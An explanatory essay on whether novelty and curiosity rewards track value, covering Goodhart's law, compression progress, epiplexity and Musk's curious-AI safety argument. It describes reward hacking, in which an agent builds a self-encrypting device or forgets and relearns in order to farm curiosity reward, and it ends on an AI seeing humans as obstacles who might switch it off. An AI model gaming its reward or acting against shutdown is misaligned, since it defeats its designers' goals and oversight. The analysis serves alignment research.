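# Novelty and open-endedness as objectives, and where they fail as stand-ins for value

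## What it means to reward novelty, and why it was hoped to track value

A system is open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things. The usual example is the evolution of life on Earth, which has produced new kinds of organism for several billion years. Researchers in artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry), evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have tried to build such systems. To tell whether they were succeeding, they devised measures of novelty, curiosity and open-endedness itself. Some then proposed using these measures as goals for AI systems, which assumes that things that score as new also tend to be worth having.

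### Optimizers, proxies and Goodhart's law

An optimizer is a procedure that searches a range of options for those that score highest on some quantity, called its objective. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats the cycle. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more.

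People can rarely express what they care about as a number, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. Exam marks are a decent proxy for knowledge as long as students just study. Once the marks matter enough, some students cheat, which raises their marks but not their knowledge. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to illustrate the law in its title, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

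Karwowski and colleagues tested how often Goodhart's law holds. They generated many small decision problems, drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one of each pair as the true goal, and blended the two to get proxies at various distances from it. Then they optimized each proxy harder and harder while tracking the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. We can learn little about novelty in particular from this figure, since the rewards were random, but it does mean that nobody can dismiss a measure just for being a proxy, because what matters is how it differs from the goal.

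*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains several ways this can happen, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the "regressional" case, the correlation is merely imperfect, so a basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players who aren't the best players. The "extremal" case is worse because strong optimization reaches unusual options, far from those on which anyone observed the correlation, where it may not hold at all. This problem may not show up under weak optimization.

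The damage from optimizing a proxy depends partly on how large the gap between the proxy and the goal can get. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct an example of over-optimization in which the gap is "heavy-tailed", meaning that enormous gaps are not especially rare, but enormous amounts of real value are rare. Intuitively, the options that the proxy ranks highest are then ranked there because of the gap. Novelty may be a proxy of this kind, since it is easy to make a long random string of letters that is almost certainly new but that nobody wants.

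This worry is familiar within the field. The two inventors of the best-known novelty-seeking algorithm co-wrote *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which applies Goodhart's law to novelty measures. The paper argues that an agent might satisfy such a measure with many solutions that differ on the surface but are all trivial. It also gives the hypothetical example of an agent that rearranges silverware forever because it can still learn each slightly new configuration. "Trivial novelty" is a convenient name for output that a measure scores as new but that people have no reason to want.

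### A measure, a search aid or a final goal

How much trivial novelty matters depends on what the novelty score is for.

A researcher can use the score purely to learn about a system. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, did this with a grid world whose agents eat one another, clone themselves and mutate. They computed evolutionary activity statistics, which record how long the components of an evolving system persist and how many new ones become established. Of 20 runs, 8 passed a basic test and none passed a stricter one that discounts persistence due to luck. Nothing in the simulation selects agents for a high score, so Goodhart's law barely applies. De Pinho and Sinapayen do suggest trying other settings and other definitions of a component, and a researcher who kept doing that until a run passed would be optimizing for the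 score. Even a score that nobody optimizes can be a bad measure. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, recall that an artificial world called Geb passed the most demanding version of the activity test, although anyone watching could see that it fell far short of nature.

Novelty can also be rewarded as a way to find something else. Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The experimenter may want a robot that walks, but the algorithm favors any gait unlike the previous gaits. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, point out that someone still has to check each candidate against the goal, or there would be no way to tell when to stop the search. That check assesses the candidate's value. If the search produces a thousand useless ways of falling over, they waste only computing time, because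 nobody has to keep them.

When novelty is the final goal, there is no such check, and whatever scores highest is the result. Schmidhuber's (2006) *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* comes close to this case. He splits an agent's reward into an external part, such as pain from hitting a wall, and an internal part for improving its model of the world, and he concentrates at first on agents whose external reward is always zero. He openly assumes from the start that building a world model is good, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity may harm the agent.

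A novelty score can work well as a search aid and badly as a final goal. Stanley and colleagues report that novelty search bred two-legged robots that walked better, on average, than robots bred for walking. They also say that if the search continues, the interesting gaits run out, leaving a nearly endless supply of jittery, chaotic movement that still counts as new. Someone who had adopted novelty as a final goal would be left with this movement, even though the score had helped find better walkers earlier in the search.

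### Where the idea came from

Christopher Langton, who named the field of artificial life, wanted to study life as it is against the background of life as it could be. In 2000, *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, by Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues, listed fourteen challenges for the field, one of which was to determine what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life. The paper treats open-endedness as something to explain. It describes artificial life as a scientific endeavor first and an engineering one second, with vast potential "for both good and harm", and lists the field's ethics as a separate challenge. Researchers who wanted to reproduce the biosphere's inventiveness in software built a series of simulated worlds. In one of these, Tierra, self-copying programs competed for a computer's resources, and parasites evolved, followed by resistance to parasites. But Tierra and similar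 worlds all struggled to keep producing anything new.

Reinforcement learning researchers came to novelty separately, through the problem of choosing which experiences to train an agent's model of its world on. An agent needs such a model to plan ahead. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent whenever the model's prediction was wrong. The agent would seek out surprises, and as the model learned to predict them, the reward would fade and the agent would move on. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described the flaw in this proposal. If part of the world is random, the model's predictions there stay wrong, so the agent keeps getting rewarded and doesn't move on. Later researchers named this the noisy TV problem, after a screen of static that would keep such an agent watching indefinitely.

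Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward learning progress, the rate at which predictions improve, rather than the size of the error. He tested it in a simulated world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. Curiosity served here as a search aid, a quicker way to reach the actual goal of a good world model. By 2006 Schmidhuber had extended the principle to fine art and music, which he described as things that let an observer discover regularities it had not known about. He later developed that idea under the name compression progress.

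Lehman and Stanley made the best-known argument for dropping fixed goals. An ordinary objective rewards candidates for getting closer to the target, but the stepping stones to an ambitious target often look nothing like it. In their example, a woven finger trap tightens when you pull your fingers apart, and you can escape only by pushing them together, which seems like the wrong direction. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to know the stepping stones in advance, so Lehman and Stanley suggest rewarding novelty as a proxy for stepping stones.

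They argue that such a search wouldn't wander forever because most task domains allow only so many behaviors. Once a simulated biped has found a few ways to fall, it can only do something new by staying upright, and eventually that means walking.

People who cite this argument often overlook that novelty is used in it as a stand-in for being a stepping stone, and that its optimism depends on the domain. The first point is a claim about search, and leaves open whether the new thing is good in itself. On the second, Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is no panacea and that it suits domains which limit the possible behaviors. The biped's body and the laws of physics keep the search from being overwhelmed by useless behaviors. They also acknowledge a departure from the older idea of open-ended evolution, which meant the continued production of *adaptive* traits. Adaptation is not the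 same as value, but it was a second condition alongside novelty, which they left out of their simpler view.

### Why novelty might track value

Stanley and colleagues make the most generous case for open-endedness. They describe evolution as a single run of a single algorithm that never seems to end and has produced photosynthesis, the flight of birds and human intelligence. Human culture looks similar. One school of music or painting leads to another with no final destination, and mathematicians opened up a whole field of geometry by relaxing one of Euclid's axioms. Even law develops somewhat like this, as legislators write rules, others look for loopholes, and the legislators write more rules. Since this kind of process "crafted human values to begin with", they think it may be easier to find the conditions that foster good values than to define such values mathematically.

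Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim about culture in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They argue that individuals and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so any AI that surpasses humans across the board must be capable of it. People also get bored, and most of us would find something missing in a world that repeated one excellent afternoon forever. Some people appear to want novelty for its own sake. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview and survey study of people who run AI agents, found users who described continued novelty as part of what they wanted from their agents. Others gave it less weight, and this difference showed up on only one of the study's three measures of how novel the agents were.

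All this makes it plausible that a good future contains a lot of novelty, but it is much weaker support for the claim that a lot of novelty makes a future good. In each example, something besides novelty selects what is kept. Organisms have to survive and reproduce, theorems need proofs, and songs need listeners who want to hear them again. Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory where visitors bred pictures, did branch out into insects, animals and faces, but human visitors chose which pictures would have offspring. So the everyday link between new and good is a correlation among things that have already passed some filter. An optimizer that works on novelty alone has no such filter, and it moves toward the region where, according to the extremal version of Goodhart's law, the correlation is least reliable.

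In the proposals of both Stanley and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues, the value comes from people. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that bicycle gears count as an innovation only where there are hills and people who care to climb them, and they doubt that anyone can measure innovation without some reference to its context. Their idea for fostering good values also relies on a designer to pick an artificial world in which gentle cooperation flourishes. Hughes and colleagues say that open-endedness must be guided toward knowledge that humans can understand and benefit from.

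### Creativity as novelty plus value

Researchers who study human creativity have long required value as well as novelty. Under what psychologists call the standard definition, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in a much-cited 2012 article, a creative product must be both original and effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who remarked in 1790 that "there can be original nonsense" and, on the common reading, required works of genius to be exemplary as well as original. The philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise as a third condition. AI researchers have adopted the standard definition. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) treats novelty and value as jointly necessary. In its setup, a language model proposes changes to a research program, and a change is kept only if it improves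 the results.

"Jointly necessary" has a precise meaning that bears on optimizers. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, ask how to combine a score for originality, $O$, with one for utility, $U$, each between 0 and 1. Adding them lets one make up for the other. An airplane built of cinderblocks, with $O = 1$ and $U = 0$, gets a total of 1, the same as a modest invention that scores 0.5 on both. They propose a weighted product instead:

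$$C = U^{\alpha} \times O^{\beta}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

With equal weights, the modest invention scores 0.5 and the cinderblock airplane scores 0, because a zero on either count makes the whole score zero. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves $C = O$, so the cinderblock airplane gets a perfect score despite having no value. An optimizer that receives only a novelty score is maximizing this version of $C$.

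Some philosophers reject the condition that something must be valuable to be creative. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. They hold that the device may still be creative, though it is useless to everyone, including its maker. If they are right, the standard definition of creativity is wrong, but novelty is no better a stand-in for value, because even creativity would not guarantee value. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about machines, that an open-ended system may produce novel, learnable things without adequately addressing value or meaning.

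People can test for open-endedness without believing that more of it is always better. De Pinho and Sinapayen hope that open-ended algorithms will one day generate new ideas in art and science, but they add in a footnote, "We do not endorse innovation as an end." They explain that innovation pursued as an end can do harm, and that they value it where it makes the lives of sentient beings less painful and perhaps more interesting.

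### Kinds of evidence

Whether novelty tracks value well enough to serve as a goal is partly an empirical question, and each kind of available evidence has limits. Formal arguments can show what would score highest under a given definition, but not whether any real system would reach it. Studies that measure novelty in artificial evolution usually don't select for it, so they are evidence about novelty as a measure and only indirectly about novelty as a goal. Controlled experiments with novelty search and curiosity rewards do reward novelty, but they typically also have a task with a known right answer, so they are better evidence about novelty as a search aid than as a final goal.

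Programmers' case reports of programs that earned novelty rewards with junk show that this failure can happen, but not how often it does. Studies of people give the most direct evidence of what people find interesting or worthwhile, but they usually cover ordinary stories, pictures or ideas, not ones that an optimizer has pushed to an extreme. Some recent systems use a language model to judge what is interesting, which replaces a formula with a proxy learned from human writing. Experiments can test how closely this proxy matches human judgment, and whether it still does when a system is optimized against it.

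## What the formal definitions of interestingness reward at their maximum

A formal definition of interestingness is a poor final goal if nobody would want the object or behavior that scores highest on it, however well the definition fits everyday examples. The oldest definitions come from information theory and the theory of computation, and noise scores highest on the two best-known of these.

### Entropy, complexity and two attempts to exclude noise

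Claude Shannon's entropy, $H(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]$, is the average number of bits it takes to communicate an outcome. Among all sources of $n$-bit strings, a sequence of $n$ fair coin flips has the highest entropy, at $n$ bits. An optimizer maximizing the entropy of its output would therefore do best by flipping fair coins.

Entropy describes a source, whereas Kolmogorov complexity measures an individual string. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops. A million zeros have a very short program, while a patternless string has none much shorter than the string itself. Patternless strings are easy to find. There are fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in $2^c$ of the $n$-bit strings has such a program. With $c = 20$, that is fewer than one in a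 million, so $n$ coin flips almost always produce a string with a complexity of at least $n - 20$ bits.

In the late 1980s, Koppel and Bennett each proposed a measure that is low for noise and also low for monotonous order. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, review both. Koppel's "sophistication" separates the structure in a string from its random details. A simple version is

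$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x) = \min_S \{K(S) : K(x \mid S) > \log_2 |S| - c\}$$

Here $S$ is a set of strings that includes $x$. The condition means that $x$ is a typical member, so even someone who knows $S$ can hardly describe $x$ more briefly than by giving its position in a list of the members. The sophistication of $x$ is the complexity of the simplest such set. It is low for both coin flips and a million zeros, because the set of all $n$-bit strings works for the first, the set containing only that string works for the second, and both sets have tiny descriptions.

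Bennett's "logical depth" of a string is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce it. A sequence of coin flips is shallow because the program can just print it, and so is a string of a million zeros, because a simple loop finishes quickly.

A definition that excludes noise can still give its highest scores to things that aren't worth having. Suppose a program scrambles a grid of cells for a trillion steps and prints a million bits of the result. If there is no shortcut, the output is very deep but useless. Highly sophisticated strings are harder to inspect. They exist, but a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's implies that nobody can prove that any specific string has a sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits.

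### Compression progress

Schmidhuber excludes noise in another way, by considering an observer who learns. The agent in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) stores everything it observes and does, and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode this record. Data are beautiful to the agent if it can encode them briefly, and interesting while their encoding is still getting shorter. Schmidhuber accordingly calls interestingness the first derivative of beauty. The agent's reward is the number of bits it has just saved:

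$$r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(\le t+1)) - C(p(t+1), h(\le t+1))$$

In this formula $h(\le t+1)$ is the record up to time $t+1$, $p(t)$ is the agent's compression program at time $t$, and $C$ is the number of bits the record takes up under a given program. Both terms refer to the same record, so the agent is rewarded for finding a better program, not for collecting more data.

An agent that sits in the dark soon has nothing left to compress, and one that watches white noise can never compress anything, so both get bored. Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, shortened the description of many falling objects at once. A listener choosing a song should avoid one they have just heard ten times, or one so strange that they can't find any pattern in it. Schmidhuber argues that science, art, music and jokes are all by-products of the drive to improve compression.

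He limits the claim. He excludes the beauty someone finds in a song because it reminds them of their first kiss, and he says that the real goal of many systems is to solve external problems. In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, he reportedly went further and proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI.

### The seed and the key

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Moshe Looks, 2010) describes a counterexample due to Steve Rayhawk. It uses a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string. The string looks like noise to an observer who has limited computing power and doesn't have the seed.

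Suppose the generator turns a seed of $n$ bits into a string of $2^n$ bits. The agent watches the string arrive and finds no pattern, so the string takes up about $2^n$ bits of its record. Then the agent looks up the seed, which was within reach all along. It can now delete the string and keep only the seed and the generator, whose program is $c$ bits long. The reward for this is

$$2^n - (n + c)$$

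With $n = 30$, the string has 1,073,741,824 bits, or about 134 megabytes. Once the agent has found the seed, it needs only those 30 bits plus the generator, which might take a few thousand. A novel of half a million characters takes 4 million bits at 8 bits per character. An agent that learned English well enough to reduce this to 1 bit per character would save 3.5 million bits, so finding one seed earns about as much reward as compressing 300 novels. Each extra bit of seed doubles the reward. Looks remarks that most people would find this kind of progress very uninteresting.

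An ordinary computer can try all of the roughly one billion 30-bit seeds, so a capable agent might compress the string without looking anything up. With a 256-bit seed, that search is infeasible, and the reward is practically the same if the string is still a billion bits long.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar example in the discussion after Schmidhuber's 2009 talk. A device picks a random key, encrypts a long and very regular stream of ones and zeros, and shows the agent the result. Later it reveals the key, which lets the agent replace the apparent noise with something like "all ones, encrypted with this key". The device then repeats the process with a new key. An agent could build the device itself and run it indefinitely without getting bored, because understanding the device doesn't help it compress the next stream before the next key arrives.

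This device earns the agent nearly as much reward as any experience of the same length can. If the agent can store data uncompressed whenever it sees no pattern, $N$ bits of experience add at most $N$ bits to its record, so compressing them later can't save more than $N$ bits. If the device encrypts a billion bits with a 256-bit key, the agent saves nearly all of them. Ordinary experience earns less per bit because the agent compresses the familiar parts on arrival, which earns nothing, and never compresses the noise.

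AI safety researchers call this kind of surprise an "unforeseen maximum". A designer considers some options, sees that the highest-scoring one is good, and concludes that maximizing the score would be good. But the agent chooses from a larger set, which contains an option that scores higher and is much worse. Schmidhuber compared science and art with darkness and static, and among those four, science and art rightly score highest on his measure.

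### Does unlimited computing time help?

Looks shows that the reward for learning the seed depends on how the agent counts computing time. If the agent ignores computing time, it can store a short piece of the string's opening and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces that piece. Together these take on the order of $n$ bits, so the string is already highly compressed and learning the actual seed brings no gain.

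The result is similar under Schmidhuber's "speed prior", which counts each doubling of running time as an extra bit of program. Testing all the seeds takes about $n \cdot 2^n$ steps, which count as $n + \log_2 n$ bits. Once the agent knows the seed, the total is about $n$ bits, so it gains only $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 5 bits for a 30-bit seed.

Neither result helps a real agent. For a 256-bit seed, the speed prior counts the search as only 264 bits, although no computer could ever finish it. Looks points out that Schmidhuber meant the principle for agents too limited to find seeds by brute force. Those agents still receive the original reward of a billion bits.

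Even for an agent with unlimited computing power, compression progress may be a poor guide to learning about the world. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with two buttons. One outputs a bit that encodes an unknown fact about the world, and the other outputs the result of a coin flip. Whichever button the agent presses first, the machine repeats that first bit forever. A compressor without information about which button is which therefore receives the same kind of record in both cases, a repeating bit. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any such compressor, the buttons can be wired so that at least one of the highest-scoring strategies presses the uninformative button, though not necessarily all of them do.

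They find a related problem with rewards for changes in belief. In another of their examples, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals only three of them, one at a time. If the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities that the agent assigns to the sixteen possibilities, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, so the agent prefers the action that teaches it less. Rewarding the number of bits learned avoids the problem in this example, because the first action then earns 4 and the second earns 3.

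### Two repairs

Looks suggests weighting compression progress by how important the data are. Pseudorandom strings would have a weight of zero, and books or pictures of faces would count for more. He calls the result less elegant but perhaps more practical.

The repair works only as well as the weights, and whoever sets them has to decide what matters. Progress on a book is then worth more than progress on static because a person has said so. The weights are also hard to define. If they depend on how the data look before decryption, an encrypted book counts as noise, and an agent would have no reason to decipher an ancient manuscript. If they depend on the decrypted content, the device can keep encrypting the same novel with new keys. An agent with a good memory for content might recognize the novel, but then the weights have to depend on what the agent already knows as well as what people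 care about.

Looks also doubts that compression progress, even when weighted, fully describes what people enjoy. People discount future rewards steeply at first and then more gently, so they tend to take what is available now and may satisfy themselves too soon. He suggests that they therefore prefer experiences that limit how fast people can absorb them, even if another experience offers more total progress.

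Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, offer a different repair. They reward the agent for improving on a fixed set of test data that it can't choose or train on. If $\mathcal{E}(\theta_t)$ is the error of the agent's model on this test at time $t$, the reward at each step is $\mathcal{E}(\theta_{t-1}) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_t)$. When these rewards are summed, the intermediate terms cancel:

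$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \mathcal{E}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_T)$$

The agent's total reward equals its improvement on the test from beginning to end. An agent that learns the key to an encrypted stream gets no reward for it, because the test doesn't include that stream.

Small changes to the setup break this guarantee. Mittal and Gupta found that when they scored progress on the agent's own stream of data, as Schmidhuber's formula does, it was about 40 times the progress on the hidden test. If the agent loses no reward when its model gets worse, it can repeatedly forget and relearn the same thing, collecting a reward each time. Scoring progress on a test small enough to memorize is also unreliable. In one experiment, the apparent progress was +2.39 while performance on fresh data got worse by 1.50.

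With a hidden test, someone has to choose the test data, which is the same decision as choosing Looks's weights. The total reward is also finite, because the error can't fall below some minimum. This limit keeps the agent from earning endless reward for junk, but it applies to discoveries too, so the goal isn't open-ended.

### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts. These could be pictures, strategies for a game or research papers. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error, or "loss", in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at any point, there is always a less predictable artifact still to come:

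$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always makes the later artifacts easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for this observer if both conditions hold. The definition gives a yes or no answer, so it has no highest score, but Hughes and colleagues hope it will let researchers search for open-ended systems. Such a search might well find whichever system meets the conditions most easily.

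Pure noise fails the novelty condition because, once the observer has learned that every outcome is equally likely, no later artifact is harder to predict than an earlier one. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. It stays novel, but it isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones.

Whether a counter that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on is open-ended depends on the observer. An observer who understands counting predicts every number perfectly, so for them the counter is neither novel nor learnable. Suppose another observer always guesses the last number they saw, and their loss is the distance between the guess and the truth. After $t$ numbers, their loss on number $T$ is $T - t$. This loss grows with $T$, which makes the counter novel, and shrinks with $t$, which makes it learnable. The counter is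 therefore open-ended for this observer, who never works out the rule.

Yudkowsky's device fails the definition in its original form, since old keys don't help with new streams. It passes if each day it prints a list of all its keys so far plus one new random key. After $t$ days the observer knows $t$ of the keys. If each key has $k$ bits, and the loss is the number of bits the observer still needs, then their loss on the list for day $T$ is $k(T - t)$. This also grows with $T$ and shrinks with $t$. The observer needn't be naive, because even a perfect statistician can't predict random keys. The keys don't have to unlock anything either, so a growing list of coin flips also satisfies the definition.

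Hughes and colleagues can answer this objection because they let the observer's loss function determine what is interesting. An observer who doesn't care about coin flips can use a loss that ignores them, and the list is then no longer novel. Hughes and colleagues also give human observers priority because the aim is to produce artifacts that people value. The definition then excludes worthless lists because a person has chosen to exclude them, and the formulas for novelty and learnability play no part in that choice.

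The limits of human memory don't help, because they end the open-endedness of an encyclopedia in the same way as that of the list of coin flips. Nobody could remember the list for long, and forgotten history doesn't improve predictions. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about a person reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles, who eventually forgets the earlier ones.

### Predicting where progress will come

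An agent can use compression progress to measure how much it has learned, but only after it has done the learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) want a measure that helps an agent decide where to spend effort next. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, they define interestingness as expected future compression progress and ask whether past progress can predict it.

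Let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ within $r$ steps. As the agent allows more steps, this length falls in sudden drops, which correspond to discoveries. Suppose the agent has followed this curve up to a point $t$ and saw the last drop at $\hat m$. If strings come from random typing, so that longer ones are less likely, the probability of another drop is

$$2^{-(t - \hat m) + O(\log \hat n)}$$

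where $\hat n$ is the length of the string. Leaving aside the logarithmic term, each additional unit of stagnation halves the chance of further progress. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter, although many practical methods direct an agent's attention by the size of its recent progress.

How much progress the agent can expect depends on which strings it expects to meet. If they come from randomly typed *programs*, simple strings are more common than if the strings themselves were typed at random. When the description is 100 units longer than the point the agent has reached, another drop is then about 99 times as likely, and the expected progress is about 2,475 times as large. Under the speed prior, the expected progress is close to zero.

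In these theorems, each unit of $t$ corresponds to a step in the busy beaver function, the longest time a program of a given length can run before stopping. This function grows faster than any computable one, so most of the running times are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion short programs in three simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. In these runs too, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average.

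None of this removes the counterexample. Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure how interesting an object is by adding it to the agent's record and seeing how far the two compress together. They say the most interesting object is one whose structure makes new descriptions of the record possible. The key to an encrypted stream in the record fits this description perfectly. The busy beaver clock hides the problem because it counts a search through $2^{256}$ seeds as taking hardly any time, so the stream looks compressible from the start. But on any physical computer, the compressed length drops when the key arrives.

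Their practical advice is to favor data or tasks on which the agent has recently made progress. This would also send the agent back to the device, because every key brings fresh progress. They consider the objection that the shape of a curve reveals nothing about content, and reply that an agent can take account of content through its prior expectations about which kinds of data will compress. But the device does provide reliable progress, so an agent with better expectations would value it more. Those expectations concern how much the agent will learn, not whether the knowledge is worth having.

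### Structure visible to a bounded observer

Finzi and colleagues come closer to excluding the device. They look for the program $P^*$ that gives the shortest total description of some data, counting both the program itself and the details it leaves unexplained, among programs that run within a time limit $T$:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \right\}$$

The length of this program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract. The second term, the "time-bounded entropy", measures what still looks random to that observer.

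The output of a good pseudorandom generator provably has almost the maximum possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The low epiplexity agrees with common sense, whereas compression progress gives an agent a huge reward for compressing that output into a short string. If the stream comes with its seed, the best program only has to include the generator, which is short and works for every later stream too. An agent that maximizes epiplexity would therefore gain little from collecting seeds.

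Data has high epiplexity when it takes a large program to predict. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that turn on or off depending on their neighbors. The models quickly learned a rule with periodic behavior and made no progress on a chaotic one. On a third, rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they picked up recurring patterns, and this rule produced the most epiplexity. Among natural data, text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small photographs had the least because over 99% of the information in them was random detail.

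This measure can still be high for data that nobody wants. A large collection of rule 54 patterns, for example, would contain plenty of structure. The simplest practical estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss during training and its final loss. By this estimate, a huge table of arbitrary facts would also score high if the model saw each fact often enough to memorize it. Finzi and colleagues say that they measure the amount of structure irrespective of its content. They propose epiplexity for choosing training data, where extra structure may be useful because a model can reuse it in other tasks. In one of their experiments, a model that learned chess from data with higher epiplexity was later better at judging positions. This is evidence that epiplexity can aid learning within a domain that people have already chosen.

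### How much this tells us about weaker optimizers

A thought experiment about a maximum can't show that a particular agent will reach it. Schmidhuber's 1991 agent had no encryption device in its simulated world, so seeking progress meant learning about its surroundings. An agent may also lack a compressor that could use the key. A neural network that predicts the next image from the previous ones has no obvious way to learn a modern cipher from examples, so the stream would remain noise to it even after the key appeared.

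Even an agent that isn't an extremely powerful optimizer could run into trouble, because it doesn't need to come near the maximum. Half a megabyte of pseudorandom data generated from a 256-bit seed already saves more bits when compressed than the novel in the earlier comparison. Pseudorandom generators are ordinary software, and an agent that can write programs and use them to compress its own record could set this up in a few lines of code.

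## Whether an AI that seeks novelty would protect what people value

None of the formal definitions of interestingness mentions people. Even so, some technologists expect a powerful, curious AI to look after humanity because people are interesting. Nobody has built an AI capable enough to test this, so the cases for and against it rest on argument rather than experiment.

### Musk's argument

Elon Musk made the best-known version of the claim in July 2023, while introducing his AI company, xAI. He said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* His reasoning went roughly like this:

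1. A maximally curious AI tries to understand the universe, so it prefers an interesting future to a dull one.
2. To a superintelligence, a future with humanity is much more interesting than a future without it. Musk thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity.
3. Therefore the AI will want humanity to continue.

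Musk also preferred curiosity to morality as a goal because anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, and because he worried that an AI trained to be good could easily flip and become the opposite. The blogger Scott Alexander, who quotes these remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), is also uncomfortable with imposing one group's morality but sees little evidence that AIs flip like this. If they did, he adds, a maximally curious AI might flip too and prefer moon dust to cities.

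Musk still makes the argument, though he promises less. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Elon Musk* (2026), that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes, and so would help it continue. He called this a matter of probabilities, and said he didn't expect people to control anything vastly more intelligent than they are. In an October interview he named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principles for AI safety, according to an edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He also compared humanity's likely position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

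In December, in an interview that 虎嗅网 translated, Musk said that people should also instill values such as freedom of thought and speech in AI. He praised a proposal he had heard at a conference, that AI should maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. Unlike novelty, this goal refers to people directly, so an AI that had it would have a reason to keep them around even if they were dull.

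### Whether people are interesting enough to keep

A maximally curious AI would compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same atoms and energy, not just with humanity's absence, as Musk does. When Patel asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether people are really the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that a maximizer doesn't stop at an option just because it beats a trivial alternative. Alexander imagines an AI that has studied human flourishing for a thousand years and begins to wonder about sentient lizard-people.

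Musk gave a better answer when Patel asked why the AI wouldn't find robots more interesting than people. He said that eliminating humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny percentage of extra robots, and the AI would never find out how humanity would have developed. He is right that the gain would be small. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with solar panels throughout the solar system could leave the whole planet alone and lose almost no energy. Humanity may also be the only example within its reach of a civilization that evolved naturally, and a researcher with a single specimen has a good reason not to destroy it. This is the best defense of the curiosity argument because it requires only that people be worth more to the AI than the small amount of matter and energy they use, not that they be the most interesting thing in the universe.

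The defense works less well for an AI that hasn't yet expanded into space. While its factories and power stations are still on Earth, people occupy much of the land it could use, and they may try to switch it off.

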